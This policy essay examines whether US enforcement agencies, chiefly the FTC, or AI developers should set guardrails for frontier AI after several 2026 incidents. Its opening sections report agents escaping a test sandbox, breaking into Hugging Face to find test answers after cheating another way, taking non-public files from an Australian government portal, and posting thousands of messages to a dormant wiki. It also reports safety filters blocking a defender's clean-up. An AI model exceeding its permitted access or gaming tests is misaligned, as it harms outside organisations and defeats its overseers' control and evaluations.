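# Enforcement agencies, developers and the guardrails for frontier AI

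## The 2026 incidents and the agencies involved

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that companies build on them. An agent is a model that can run programs, visit websites and work through long tasks with little supervision. Developers are the small number of companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A guardrail is a limit or safeguard on how people build, test, release or use such a system, whoever sets it.

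Developers of frontier AI have mostly chosen their own guardrails. That choice became a political issue during 2026, when some of their AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. Consumer protection and competition agencies already have legal powers over these companies. People now disagree about whether the agencies should use those powers to decide what safeguards frontier AI must have, and about how much existing law would let them do. The dispute is sharpest in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several developers.

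### Guardrails and the two ways to impose them

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing before release, one kind of guardrail. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reports that the order requests that AI companies let the federal government evaluate their products before a wider release. Because this is only a request, companies can decline.

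Other guardrails limit what an agent can reach. OpenAI runs many of its tests in "sandboxes", virtual computers isolated from the rest of its systems. The company decides which programs the model may use there and what its actions can affect. Some tests run without an internet connection, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a developer five days after becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities, and the public does not see them, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

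Company rules and public rules already overlap. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that sets out how its safety practices align with the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (OpenAI, 2026).

Public authorities can act before harm or after it. Rules made in advance set out what every company must do before anyone gets hurt, just as a drug maker must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Enforcement after the fact starts from a general prohibition, such as the ban on deceiving consumers. An agency investigates a company's conduct, has to prove that it broke the law, and then seeks a remedy. Advance rules can prevent the first injury, but they go out of date, and whoever writes them has to understand the technology well enough. General prohibitions apply even to products that no legislator foresaw, but companies learn what the law requires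 one case at a time, often after people have been harmed.

The division is not strict. Some of the general prohibitions cover conduct that is likely to cause injury, so an agency can sometimes act before any damage occurs. A case about past conduct also often ends in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company to specified conduct in future. Such an order can work as a guardrail for the company that signs it, and is the main way an enforcement agency could end up setting safeguards for frontier AI.

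### The American agencies

Congress created the FTC in 1914. It is a civil agency, so it can investigate and sue companies but cannot prosecute anyone for a crime. Its authority covers most of the economy, with exceptions that include banks, common carriers such as airlines, and most nonprofit organisations. Section 5 of the FTC Act gives the agency two prohibitions to enforce:

- **Unfair or deceptive practices.** A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. A false claim about a product's safety is a typical case of deception. The FTC has treated careless handling of customers' data as unfair.
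- **Unfair methods of competition.** This prohibition concerns conduct toward rivals or toward the market as a whole. It takes in what the other antitrust statutes forbid, such as price-fixing, and extends somewhat beyond them.

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division enforces competition law. It shares much of that work with the FTC, but it alone can bring criminal charges, chiefly against competitors who fix prices or divide up markets. It has no general mandate to protect consumers from deception or unsafe products. It matters to frontier AI mainly because developers may want to make agreements with one another, including on safety.

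State attorneys general are the chief legal officers of the states, and voters elect most of them. Without needing the FTC's permission, they can enforce their own states' laws against unfair and deceptive practices and sue under federal antitrust law on behalf of their residents. The Next Web reported that fifteen states demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face intrusion be preserved, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the intrusion. In October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, according to Tech Policy Press.

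### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where AI researchers share models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It gave them a difficult test in sandboxes with no direct internet access, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to see the models' full ability. The agents found a way onto the internet anyway. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and over the weekend of 11 July they broke into its servers to look for them. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI's later review found that most of the agents had already got the answers by cheating in another way, and that the whole effort did not improve their scores.

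Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several of the company's credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets. It had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and was still checking whether the attack had affected partners' or customers' data. OpenAI's review found that its agents had also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other online services. The known damage therefore fell mostly on another business rather than on OpenAI's customers, which is awkward for agencies whose mandate is to protect consumers.

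Guardrails hindered the clean-up. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. It added that it was not arguing against safety measures. Still, the episode shows that a badly fitted safeguard causes problems too, sometimes for people who had no say in it.

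Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. But OpenAI's review, published on 26 August, revealed that one of its teams had already seen agents reaching the internet without permission, and leaving messages for one another, in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not see the significance of this.

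Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, pointed to this kind of discrepancy. She contrasted chief executives' talk of agents "going rogue" with reports that the companies were "very much on notice", in an interview reported in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). OpenAI's account supports a weaker version of the charge, that somebody inside the company had seen the warning signs but the information did not reach the people who needed it.

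### The breach of the Medicare portal

An earlier incident came to light later. Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and a government agency, Services Australia, runs an online portal with statistics about it. In the early hours of 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, working on a request to research medical spending, got into that portal and took both public and non-public files. It had just tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. Like the agents in the Hugging Face case, it lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. (An early Associated Press story put the breach on 18 July. That is probably a slip for 18 June, which was still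 the date in the United States.)

The files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, and the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). But the delay in reporting the breach angered the government. OpenAI's security team had the breach on record by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September, after a telephone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

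The victim was warned 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 of those days. Better monitoring would have shortened the time before OpenAI found out, and a reporting deadline would have shortened the wait after that. Under a five-day rule like the EU's, a report would have been due by the middle of August if the breach had counted as serious. The Australian government was also slow. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days. Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach themselves. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that an inquiry will examine that failure and whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

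### Later disclosures

In early September, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective described a third case. They had found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German software developers' wiki that had been dormant for years. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which, at least as Fortune (2026) relayed the exchange, did not fully address the allegation about executives.

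OpenAI argued in its defence that the industry has no standard for reporting cases in which a model behaves in unintended ways without causing a security breach. The Next Web took this argument seriously, since a dead wiki full of agents' messages does not fit cleanly into any category in the European code. But the lack of a standard also left OpenAI free to decide what the public should know.

OpenAI then promised a disclosure framework, and by 17 September it had published its first six reports under it (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On 2 October it revealed that an agent had hacked a second Australian government agency. Four more cases followed in mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them "critical", yet had taken months to find or disclose them.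 That brought the published total to 19, most of them from May or June. OpenAI told ITPro that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

Anthropic also disclosed an incident over the summer, in which a faulty test set-up connected its agents to the real internet, and about a week later OpenAI reported a similar error by Irregular, an outside testing firm, according to the news agency AAP. OpenAI's record looks the longest partly because it has published so much, so the number of disclosures is a poor measure of which developer is the most careless. It is more informative that someone other than the developer was the first to tell the public about the Hugging Face, Medicare portal and wiki incidents.

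### Chronology and the answers on offer

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June | President Trump signs an order requesting government evaluation of AI models before release |
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal |
| 11–12 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, source unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
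| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full review |
| 4–5 September | Researchers describe the wiki incident and OpenAI acknowledges it |
| 10 September | OpenAI notifies Services Australia |
| 23 September | Albanese makes the Medicare breach public |
| 29 September | AI company leaders sign a voluntary self-policing accord at the White House |
| 30 September | The FTC confirms an investigation that it opened in the summer |
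| 2 October | OpenAI reveals a hack of a second Australian agency |
| 14 October | Eight state attorneys general sue OpenAI |
| 16 October | Fortune reports four further OpenAI incidents |
| 23 November | The Australian government releases its correspondence about the Medicare breach |
| 1 December | Information Age publishes a timeline from that correspondence; AI safety legislation is due in 2027 |

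The FTC's investigation was the first major US regulatory action after the incidents (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). It became public a day after the companies had promised to police themselves. By then, people were giving four different answers to the question of who should set the guardrails.

One camp wants enforcement agencies to use the law they already have. Khan argues for investigations into what happens "behind the curtain" at AI companies, and regards self-regulation by large technology firms as a proven failure. The September accord, which Trump called "morally" binding, reflects the opposite view, that developers should write the rules and police themselves. A third camp wants a new regulator with the power to set and check requirements in advance. Khan partly agrees, since she also wants Congress to legislate and cites the precedents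 of railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. Advocates of restraint want government to avoid general requirements while the evidence is thin, and to intervene only where someone can show a concrete harm.

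## The case for setting guardrails through enforcement

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from June 2021 to January 2025, is the best-known advocate of using existing law to restrain AI developers. On 13 September 2026 she wrote on X that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books" and that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous, unvetted or defective products (Wright, *A Reminder From Lina Khan*, 2026). She then argued in a New York Times article that there are "plenty of laws on the books" to rein in the largest AI companies, and urged their use. NPR broadcast an interview with her about the article on 1 October (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*, 2026).

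Khan held this position well before the summer's incidents. As FTC chair, she told a Stanford audience that the agency would not accept claims of innovation as "cover for lawbreaking" (SIEPR, *FTC's Lina Khan warns Big Tech over AI*). On 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, she told the economist Paul Krugman that firms in Washington sometimes use a new technology to argue that existing laws no longer apply (transcript in Krugman's *Lina Khan on AI and More*, 2026).

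### Khan's argument

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive practices without naming any technology, so it covers a company that misleads customers through a chatbot just as it covers one that misleads them through a brochure. Khan also lists product liability, tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), public nuisance and the laws against cybersecurity breaches as laws that could apply. She called the idea of a blanket exemption for AI "totally laughable" in an ABC interview quoted in IANS's *AI self-policing proven failure* (2026). In her post on X, she also raised competition law, citing a 1934 Supreme Court decision about companies that push their rivals into bad practices.

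Hardly anyone disputes that these laws apply to AI companies. It is harder to determine whether a particular developer has broken one of them, and so far Khan has only called for investigation. Some of the laws on her list are mainly for private plaintiffs to enforce. The FTC, for instance, cannot bring a product liability suit on behalf of an injured person.

While Khan was at the FTC, the agency set one guardrail under general law, without needing a statute on AI. Some companies had started to rewrite their terms of service so that they could train AI models on material customers had already stored with them, such as emails. Khan told Krugman that the FTC warned that such after-the-fact changes could be illegal.

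Khan also wants to know whether individual executives are liable. Asked about leaders who never intended their models to misbehave, she told ABC News that "very serious questions" arise when agents repeatedly behave dangerously and companies keep developing them in the same way. The FTC has pursued executives over careless security before. In 2022, under Khan, it brought a case against Drizly, an online alcohol marketplace, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, after a breach exposed data on about 2.5 million people. It alleged that both had learned of the security problems two years before the breach. Under the settlement, if Rellas runs another company that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must set up a security programme there. The case was civil; criminal charges would have to come from the Justice Department or state prosecutors, who usually also have to prove a guilty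 state of mind.

Khan also wants Congress to legislate, so she does not think existing law is enough. She argues for enforcing it in the meantime, although she doubts that the present FTC will do it well.

### The lesson of social media

Khan's main evidence against self-regulation is the history of social media. She argues that about a decade ago the large platforms also suggested that existing laws did not fit their technology and offered to police themselves. In her account, Meta then concealed evidence that its products were harming children. She regards the September accord, whose internal controls and external audits no one can legally enforce, as the same mistake.

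The Capitol Forum's June 2026 article *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* makes a similar comparison with tobacco. It argues that OpenAI knew before the wide release of ChatGPT that its models tended to flatter users and agree with them, and asks whether the company kept a harmful trait because it was good for business. The comparison is most persuasive where a company knew about a harm and kept quiet. It fits the Hugging Face intrusion less well, because OpenAI's own review suggests the warning signs did not reach its leaders.

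Social media is an awkward example for supporters of enforcement because the platforms already faced some enforcement. Facebook signed an FTC consent order on privacy in 2012, and seven years later the agency fined it $5 billion for breaking that order. According to *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge* (2019), by Chris Hoofnagle, Woodrow Hartzog and Daniel Solove, some people praised the fine and the new oversight that came with it, while others thought the fine trivial beside Facebook's profits. They are broadly sympathetic to the FTC, but they concluded that it needed help from Congress. This history supports Khan's claim that voluntary promises are weak, but it also shows that a consent order can fail for years.

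Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, instead blames the failures of social media on Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. She argues that the platforms became careless because the people they harmed could not sue them. If she is right, whether people can still sue AI companies matters more than the accord, which gave the companies that signed it no immunity.

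### Teachout on liability and investors

Teachout set out her argument in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), published three days before the accord. She observes that AI companies have been warning of catastrophe while asking for their own regulator, a federal override of state AI laws and permission to coordinate without breaching antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, has also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

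Teachout mainly argues that liability prevents harm by making dangerous products hard to finance. A company whose product hurts people can expect to pay damages and penalties. It must disclose such risks before it sells shares to the public, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can stop the sale if it does not. Investors who read the disclosure will stay away. The company can foresee all this, so it does not build the product. She points out that lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug makers to reveal risks that regulators had missed. Information from these cases then led to further regulation, such as seat belt rules.

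This is also partly why she objects to letting developers coordinate. She says that companies can share safety information without an antitrust exemption, and that a cartel of the largest developers would be powerful enough to escape the usual pressure of liability.

Teachout next argues that a company can escape a single national regulator by winning over that regulator alone, but would find it much harder to win over the federal agencies, fifty state attorneys general and every private plaintiff with a right to sue. The response to the Hugging Face intrusion gives her argument some support. While a Republican White House preferred a voluntary approach, fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve evidence, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, as MLex (2026) reported.

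From this she concludes that a special regime for AI would be a bad trade, giving companies immunity from laws that courts have developed over generations in exchange for a new body that is easier to control. Teachout wants further safety laws added to the existing ones. Her objection is therefore strongest against proposals that combine a new regulator with immunity or an override of state law. A regulator that left other enforcers' powers alone would not remove the protections she wants to keep.

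Some people who favour light regulation also dislike special regimes for AI. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, Daniel Lyons argues that heavier penalties for AI than for other technologies would deter people from using it and favour large firms over start-ups. He and Teachout agree that general law should govern AI, but they want that law to do very different things.

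The part of Teachout's argument about investors is the easiest to check, and the evidence is mixed. Investors have put enormous sums into companies whose staff talk openly about disaster. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at more than 10 percent. The same month Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety", which looks more like the effect Teachout describes. But Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspect that the talk of slowing down may have more to do with the companies' finances than with safety.

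The mechanism will also probably work worst for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt it, making the disaster ten times bigger costs the shareholders nothing extra. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who defends applying old liability law to new technology in Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, has proposed a remedy in his academic work. Courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct had risked a catastrophe, so that companies paid for the risk while they were still solvent. It is far from certain that courts would agree.

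Private lawsuits have further weaknesses. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* that lawyers have struggled to apply negligence to software because it is hard to say what a careful developer would have done. Most software also comes under contracts that disclaim the maker's liability. Ball adds in Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed* that plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money, who may not be the party most at fault. These objections apply less to public agencies, which do not need a large payout to justify a case and whose powers do not depend on the customer's contract. But an agency still has to say what a careful developer would have done.

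### How settlements came to work like precedent

The FTC has faced that problem before. According to IANS, Khan said in her ABC interview that the agency's cybersecurity cases offer "very readily available analogies" to what is happening with AI. In the late 1990s the FTC began enforcing companies' privacy policies, treating a broken promise as a deceptive practice. From 2005 it also brought cases against companies whose weak security had let hackers reach customers' data. Congress had never passed a general law on privacy or data security.

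Almost all of these cases ended in settlements, so judges rarely explained what the law required. Usually, the FTC investigated a company and drafted a complaint that listed its failings, and the company agreed to an order without admitting that it had broken the law. The FTC then published both documents, and lawyers for other companies read them to work out what might get their own clients into trouble. Solove and Hartzog compare this close reading to the way people study statements by the chairman of the Federal Reserve.

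In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), Solove and Hartzog argue that this process was functionally equivalent to common law, which judges build up case by case. Its standards became more specific until some resembled rules. The FTC also adopted good practice from the industry and set some minimum protections that applied whatever a company had promised. Unfair design, unfair default settings and retroactive changes to a policy became grounds for action. The warning to companies that wanted to train AI on old emails followed from the cases on retroactive changes.

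The orders included many of the measures that people now want from AI developers. They could require a company to set up a comprehensive privacy or security programme, undergo assessments by independent professionals, keep records, report on its compliance and notify the people affected.

Critics, including the law professor Gus Hurwitz in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016), reply that this is common law in name only. In a real common law system, the parties bring their disputes to a neutral judge, who hears both sides and gives reasons that a higher court can review. The FTC, by contrast, chooses whom to accuse and writes the complaint. The company then often settles because fighting would cost more, so the terms may reflect the agency's bargaining power more than a correct reading of the law. Other companies had no chance to argue against the standard and are not formally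 bound by it, yet they feel pressure to follow it.

Rybnicek and Wright (2014), in *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, likewise judged the case-by-case method a failure and called for formal guidelines. They were writing about the ban on unfair methods of competition, but they responded directly to Solove and Hartzog, and Wright was an FTC commissioner at the time. Critics disagree on the remedy. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* urges the agency to move closer to a true common law approach instead of developing a rigid general theory of harm.

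Solove and Hartzog seem right about how companies behaved, and Hurwitz seems right that the standards had hardly been tested. Two companies eventually refused to settle, and their cases show how the method fares in court.

### Wyndham and LabMD

Hackers broke into the computer systems of Wyndham, a hotel group, three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that they took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to its complaint, Wyndham had let hotels store card numbers in readable text and had failed to put firewalls between the hotels' systems, its own network and the internet. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros". After the first attack, the company did not watch for the malware the hackers had used, and they used it again.

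Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the case, arguing that the FTC had no authority over cybersecurity and had never told companies what security the law required. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). It held that weak security could count as an unfair practice even though hackers did the immediate damage, because a company can be liable for harm it should have foreseen. The court added that conduct can be unfair before any injury happens, if injury is likely. It also found that the narrower data laws Congress passed later had not removed the FTC's authority over cybersecurity.

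The court held that Wyndham was entitled to fair warning of what the statute meant, but not to a precise account of the FTC's views on cybersecurity. The agency's guidebook on protecting data and its complaints against other companies for similar failings had helped give that warning. The court also thought Wyndham should have realised it had a problem after hackers had broken in twice. But it agreed with Wyndham that the earlier consent orders were of little use as a guide to the law because the companies had admitted nothing, which supports Hurwitz's position.

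The FTC could therefore bring such cases without first writing rules on data security, as Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority* (2015) explained to the law firm's clients. The court had assumed that the FTC's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and Wyndham settled a few months later without a trial.

LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Atlanta, litigated its case to the end. An employee had exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients by installing a file-sharing program on a work computer. The FTC ruled in 2016 that the laboratory's security was unreasonable and ordered it to create a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect the data. In 2018 another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, threw out the order.

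The court assumed for the sake of argument that careless security could be an unfair practice, without deciding whether LabMD had broken the law. It objected that the order did not specify what LabMD had to do. If the FTC later asked a judge to punish LabMD because its security programme lacked a particular safeguard, experts for each side would disagree about whether a reasonable programme needed it, and nothing in the order would settle the matter. The judge would end up rewriting the order and, in effect, supervising the company's business.

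The FTC responded by making its data security orders more specific. From 2019, the orders named measures such as staff training, access controls, monitoring and encryption, and required yearly reports to the company's board.

### Applying the precedent to AI

Several of the 2026 incidents involved familiar security failings. OpenAI failed to isolate its tests from the internet and was slow to find and report the Medicare breach. The complaint against Wyndham also covered poor separation of networks, failure to detect intrusions and a bad response to them. An agency could fairly easily say what a careful company would have done on these points.

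According to Wimbish and Dayen, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. If the right people at OpenAI knew about the first attack, the company would find it hard to argue that the second was unforeseeable, which is why Khan's question about what executives knew, and when, matters so much.

After LabMD, an order to test models "safely" would probably be too vague to enforce. The FTC would do better to require that hacking tests run on machines with no route to the internet, that staff review the logs within a set number of days, and that the company promptly notify anyone whose systems its agents enter. But precise terms go out of date, and FTC data security orders often last twenty years, while developers release new models every few months. A general prohibition therefore loses some of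 its flexibility when an agency turns it into an enforceable order.

Agencies have much less to rely on for other safeguards. By 2008 security professionals agreed that companies should change default passwords, but no comparable agreement exists on how much testing a frontier model needs before release, or on how to tell whether an agent will respect the limits of its task. An agency that brought a case on such a question would be choosing the standard itself, and a court might reasonably ask how the developer could have known it.

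Published guidance would help here, as the guidebook did in Wyndham, but the FTC has been removing some of its guidance. In March 2025 it deleted more than 300 posts, most of them from Khan's time and critical of large technology and AI companies, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. The deletions do not change the law, and the old complaints are still public, but a developer can now more easily claim that it had no warning about AI in particular. TechFreedom (2025), a technology policy think tank, has asked the agency to issue guidance on which AI practices it considers unfair or deceptive.

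The number of companies also matters. The FTC had brought more than 50 data security cases by August 2015, according to the law firm Wiley in *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015). The cases involved businesses across the economy, and other businesses could learn from each one. The handful of frontier developers will never produce that many cases. But precedent would also matter less, because separate orders against five or six companies would directly bind most of the industry.

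The FTC developed its security standards through a long series of breaches, and that way of learning is the hardest thing to transfer to frontier AI. Most of those breaches cost people money that banks could refund. The agency may act when harm is merely likely, but it would have little experience to help it prove that a model was likely to cause an unprecedented kind of disaster.

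## The case for leaving guardrails to developers

An agency that sued a developer over poor testing before release would first have to define good testing, and most of the people who could define it work for developers. Supporters of self-regulation therefore want the companies to choose the safeguards themselves. They add that a company can change a safeguard much faster than a government can change a rule, and that companies have their own reasons to avoid a disaster.

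### Knowledge, speed and reputation

A developer studies a model long before customers see it, and holds the training data and the records of every test. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists seven safeguards that a frontier model might need, including checking training data for security flaws, making the model harder to trick, and monitoring for illicit requests. Ball argues that only the developer can take primary responsibility for any of them. The Medicare breach partly supports this, because it was found by OpenAI rather than by Australia's security agencies.

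Developers can also act quickly. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI cut off live internet access during frontier training and built a central system that can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). By contrast, the FTC's case against Wyndham ended in 2015, six years after the last of the attacks on the hotel group.

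Outside rules may also lock in a poor method. Many proposals define a frontier model by a threshold, such as the amount of computing power used to train it. Ball points out that the frontier keeps moving, so a threshold that covers only the largest companies today will later cover small ones that may be unable to comply. A threshold can also miss the models it was meant to cover. Developers found that they could make a model much more capable by training it further in reasoning after the main training run, and many earlier thresholds would not have covered the result. Some models now change almost weekly, which makes it hard to say which model a rule applies to. Ball would rather regulate the company as a whole, including its internal models and research practices.

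This is an argument against badly designed rules more than against public rules in general, since a legislature could regulate companies instead of models. Developers choose bad safeguards too, such as the filters that hindered Hugging Face's clean-up, but a company can correct a filter without going through a court or a legislature.

Reputation should give developers a reason to be careful, because businesses will not buy agents that might break into someone else's systems. But customers can only react to what they know, and the developer often decides what they find out. A company that reports every incident may look more dangerous than a rival that keeps quiet, so fear of a bad reputation can encourage secrecy as well as care.

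### Ball's proposal for private governance

Ball does not want to leave companies entirely to themselves. He proposes that private organisations set and check the standards while the government supervises those organisations. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature passes a law allowing a public authority to license private governance bodies. The authority can license as many as it likes.
2. Each body develops its own standards and ways of checking them. The bodies compete on cost and method.
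3. A developer may opt in to oversight by one of them. The body checks whether the developer meets a heightened standard of care, and certifies it if so.
4. A certified developer gets protection from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models.
5. The body can withdraw this protection from a developer that stops complying, and the authority can take away the licence of a body that ignores violations. The protection does not cover reckless or deceitful conduct by the developer.

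If a fraudster used a certified model to write convincing emails and emptied someone's bank account, the victim could still sue the fraudster but normally not the developer. A developer that didn't join the certification scheme would face the same lawsuits as it does now.

Ball wants several bodies because nobody yet knows the best way to govern frontier AI, and competition would let different approaches prove themselves. A private body could also pass safety information between companies that worry about breaching antitrust law if they share it directly. (Zephyr Teachout, as the previous section explained, thinks they can already share it lawfully.)

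The protection covers only misuse by customers. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, so the company would probably still have been liable for that intrusion. Ball also leaves consumer protection law outside the basic bargain, so the FTC could still sue a certified developer for deceiving the public. His plan could therefore operate alongside agency enforcement, but it conflicts much more directly with Teachout's view that private lawsuits keep companies careful.

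Developers may not join. Legal protection is valuable only to a company that expects to lose lawsuits, and Ball himself has observed that lawyers struggle to apply negligence to software. If courts seldom hold developers responsible for what customers do, developers have little reason to accept extra oversight in return for immunity.

The other danger is that developers will choose the most lenient body. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Ball includes safeguards against private bodies competing on leniency, but they depend on a public authority that can recognise lax supervision. That authority would need some of the expertise that governments are said to lack. It would probably need less expertise than a regulator writing the standards, because it could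 compare the private bodies and look at which certified companies had accidents.

### The September accord

The accord that Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026 also uses private auditors, but without Ball's public licensing or legal reward. It is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and Trump published the two-page text on his social media site, Truth Social. Four of the leaders were chief executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The other two were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

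The text makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
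- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that the four steps are not legally enforceable for now, though the text leaves open the possibility of making them law. Trump called the agreement "morally" binding. Earlier that day he had promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

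Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. The computer scientist Robin Jia told them he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. But in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

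The government has a role in following up. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its first action was to tell companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that this followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force warned it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". That sounds less like self-policing than the accord did, although a warning is not a legal penalty.

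The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the task force on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up an in-house safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
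| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

Outsiders will be able to check some of this easily, such as whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether the audit is any good. The company hires the auditor, the minimum standards are internal, and the auditor reports to the company's board. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Even the board meeting is only something the companies "will aim to have", in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

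The compulsory and voluntary approaches also overlap at the FTC. The agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. A company that falsely claims in public to follow the accord may be deceiving its customers, which the FTC can punish.

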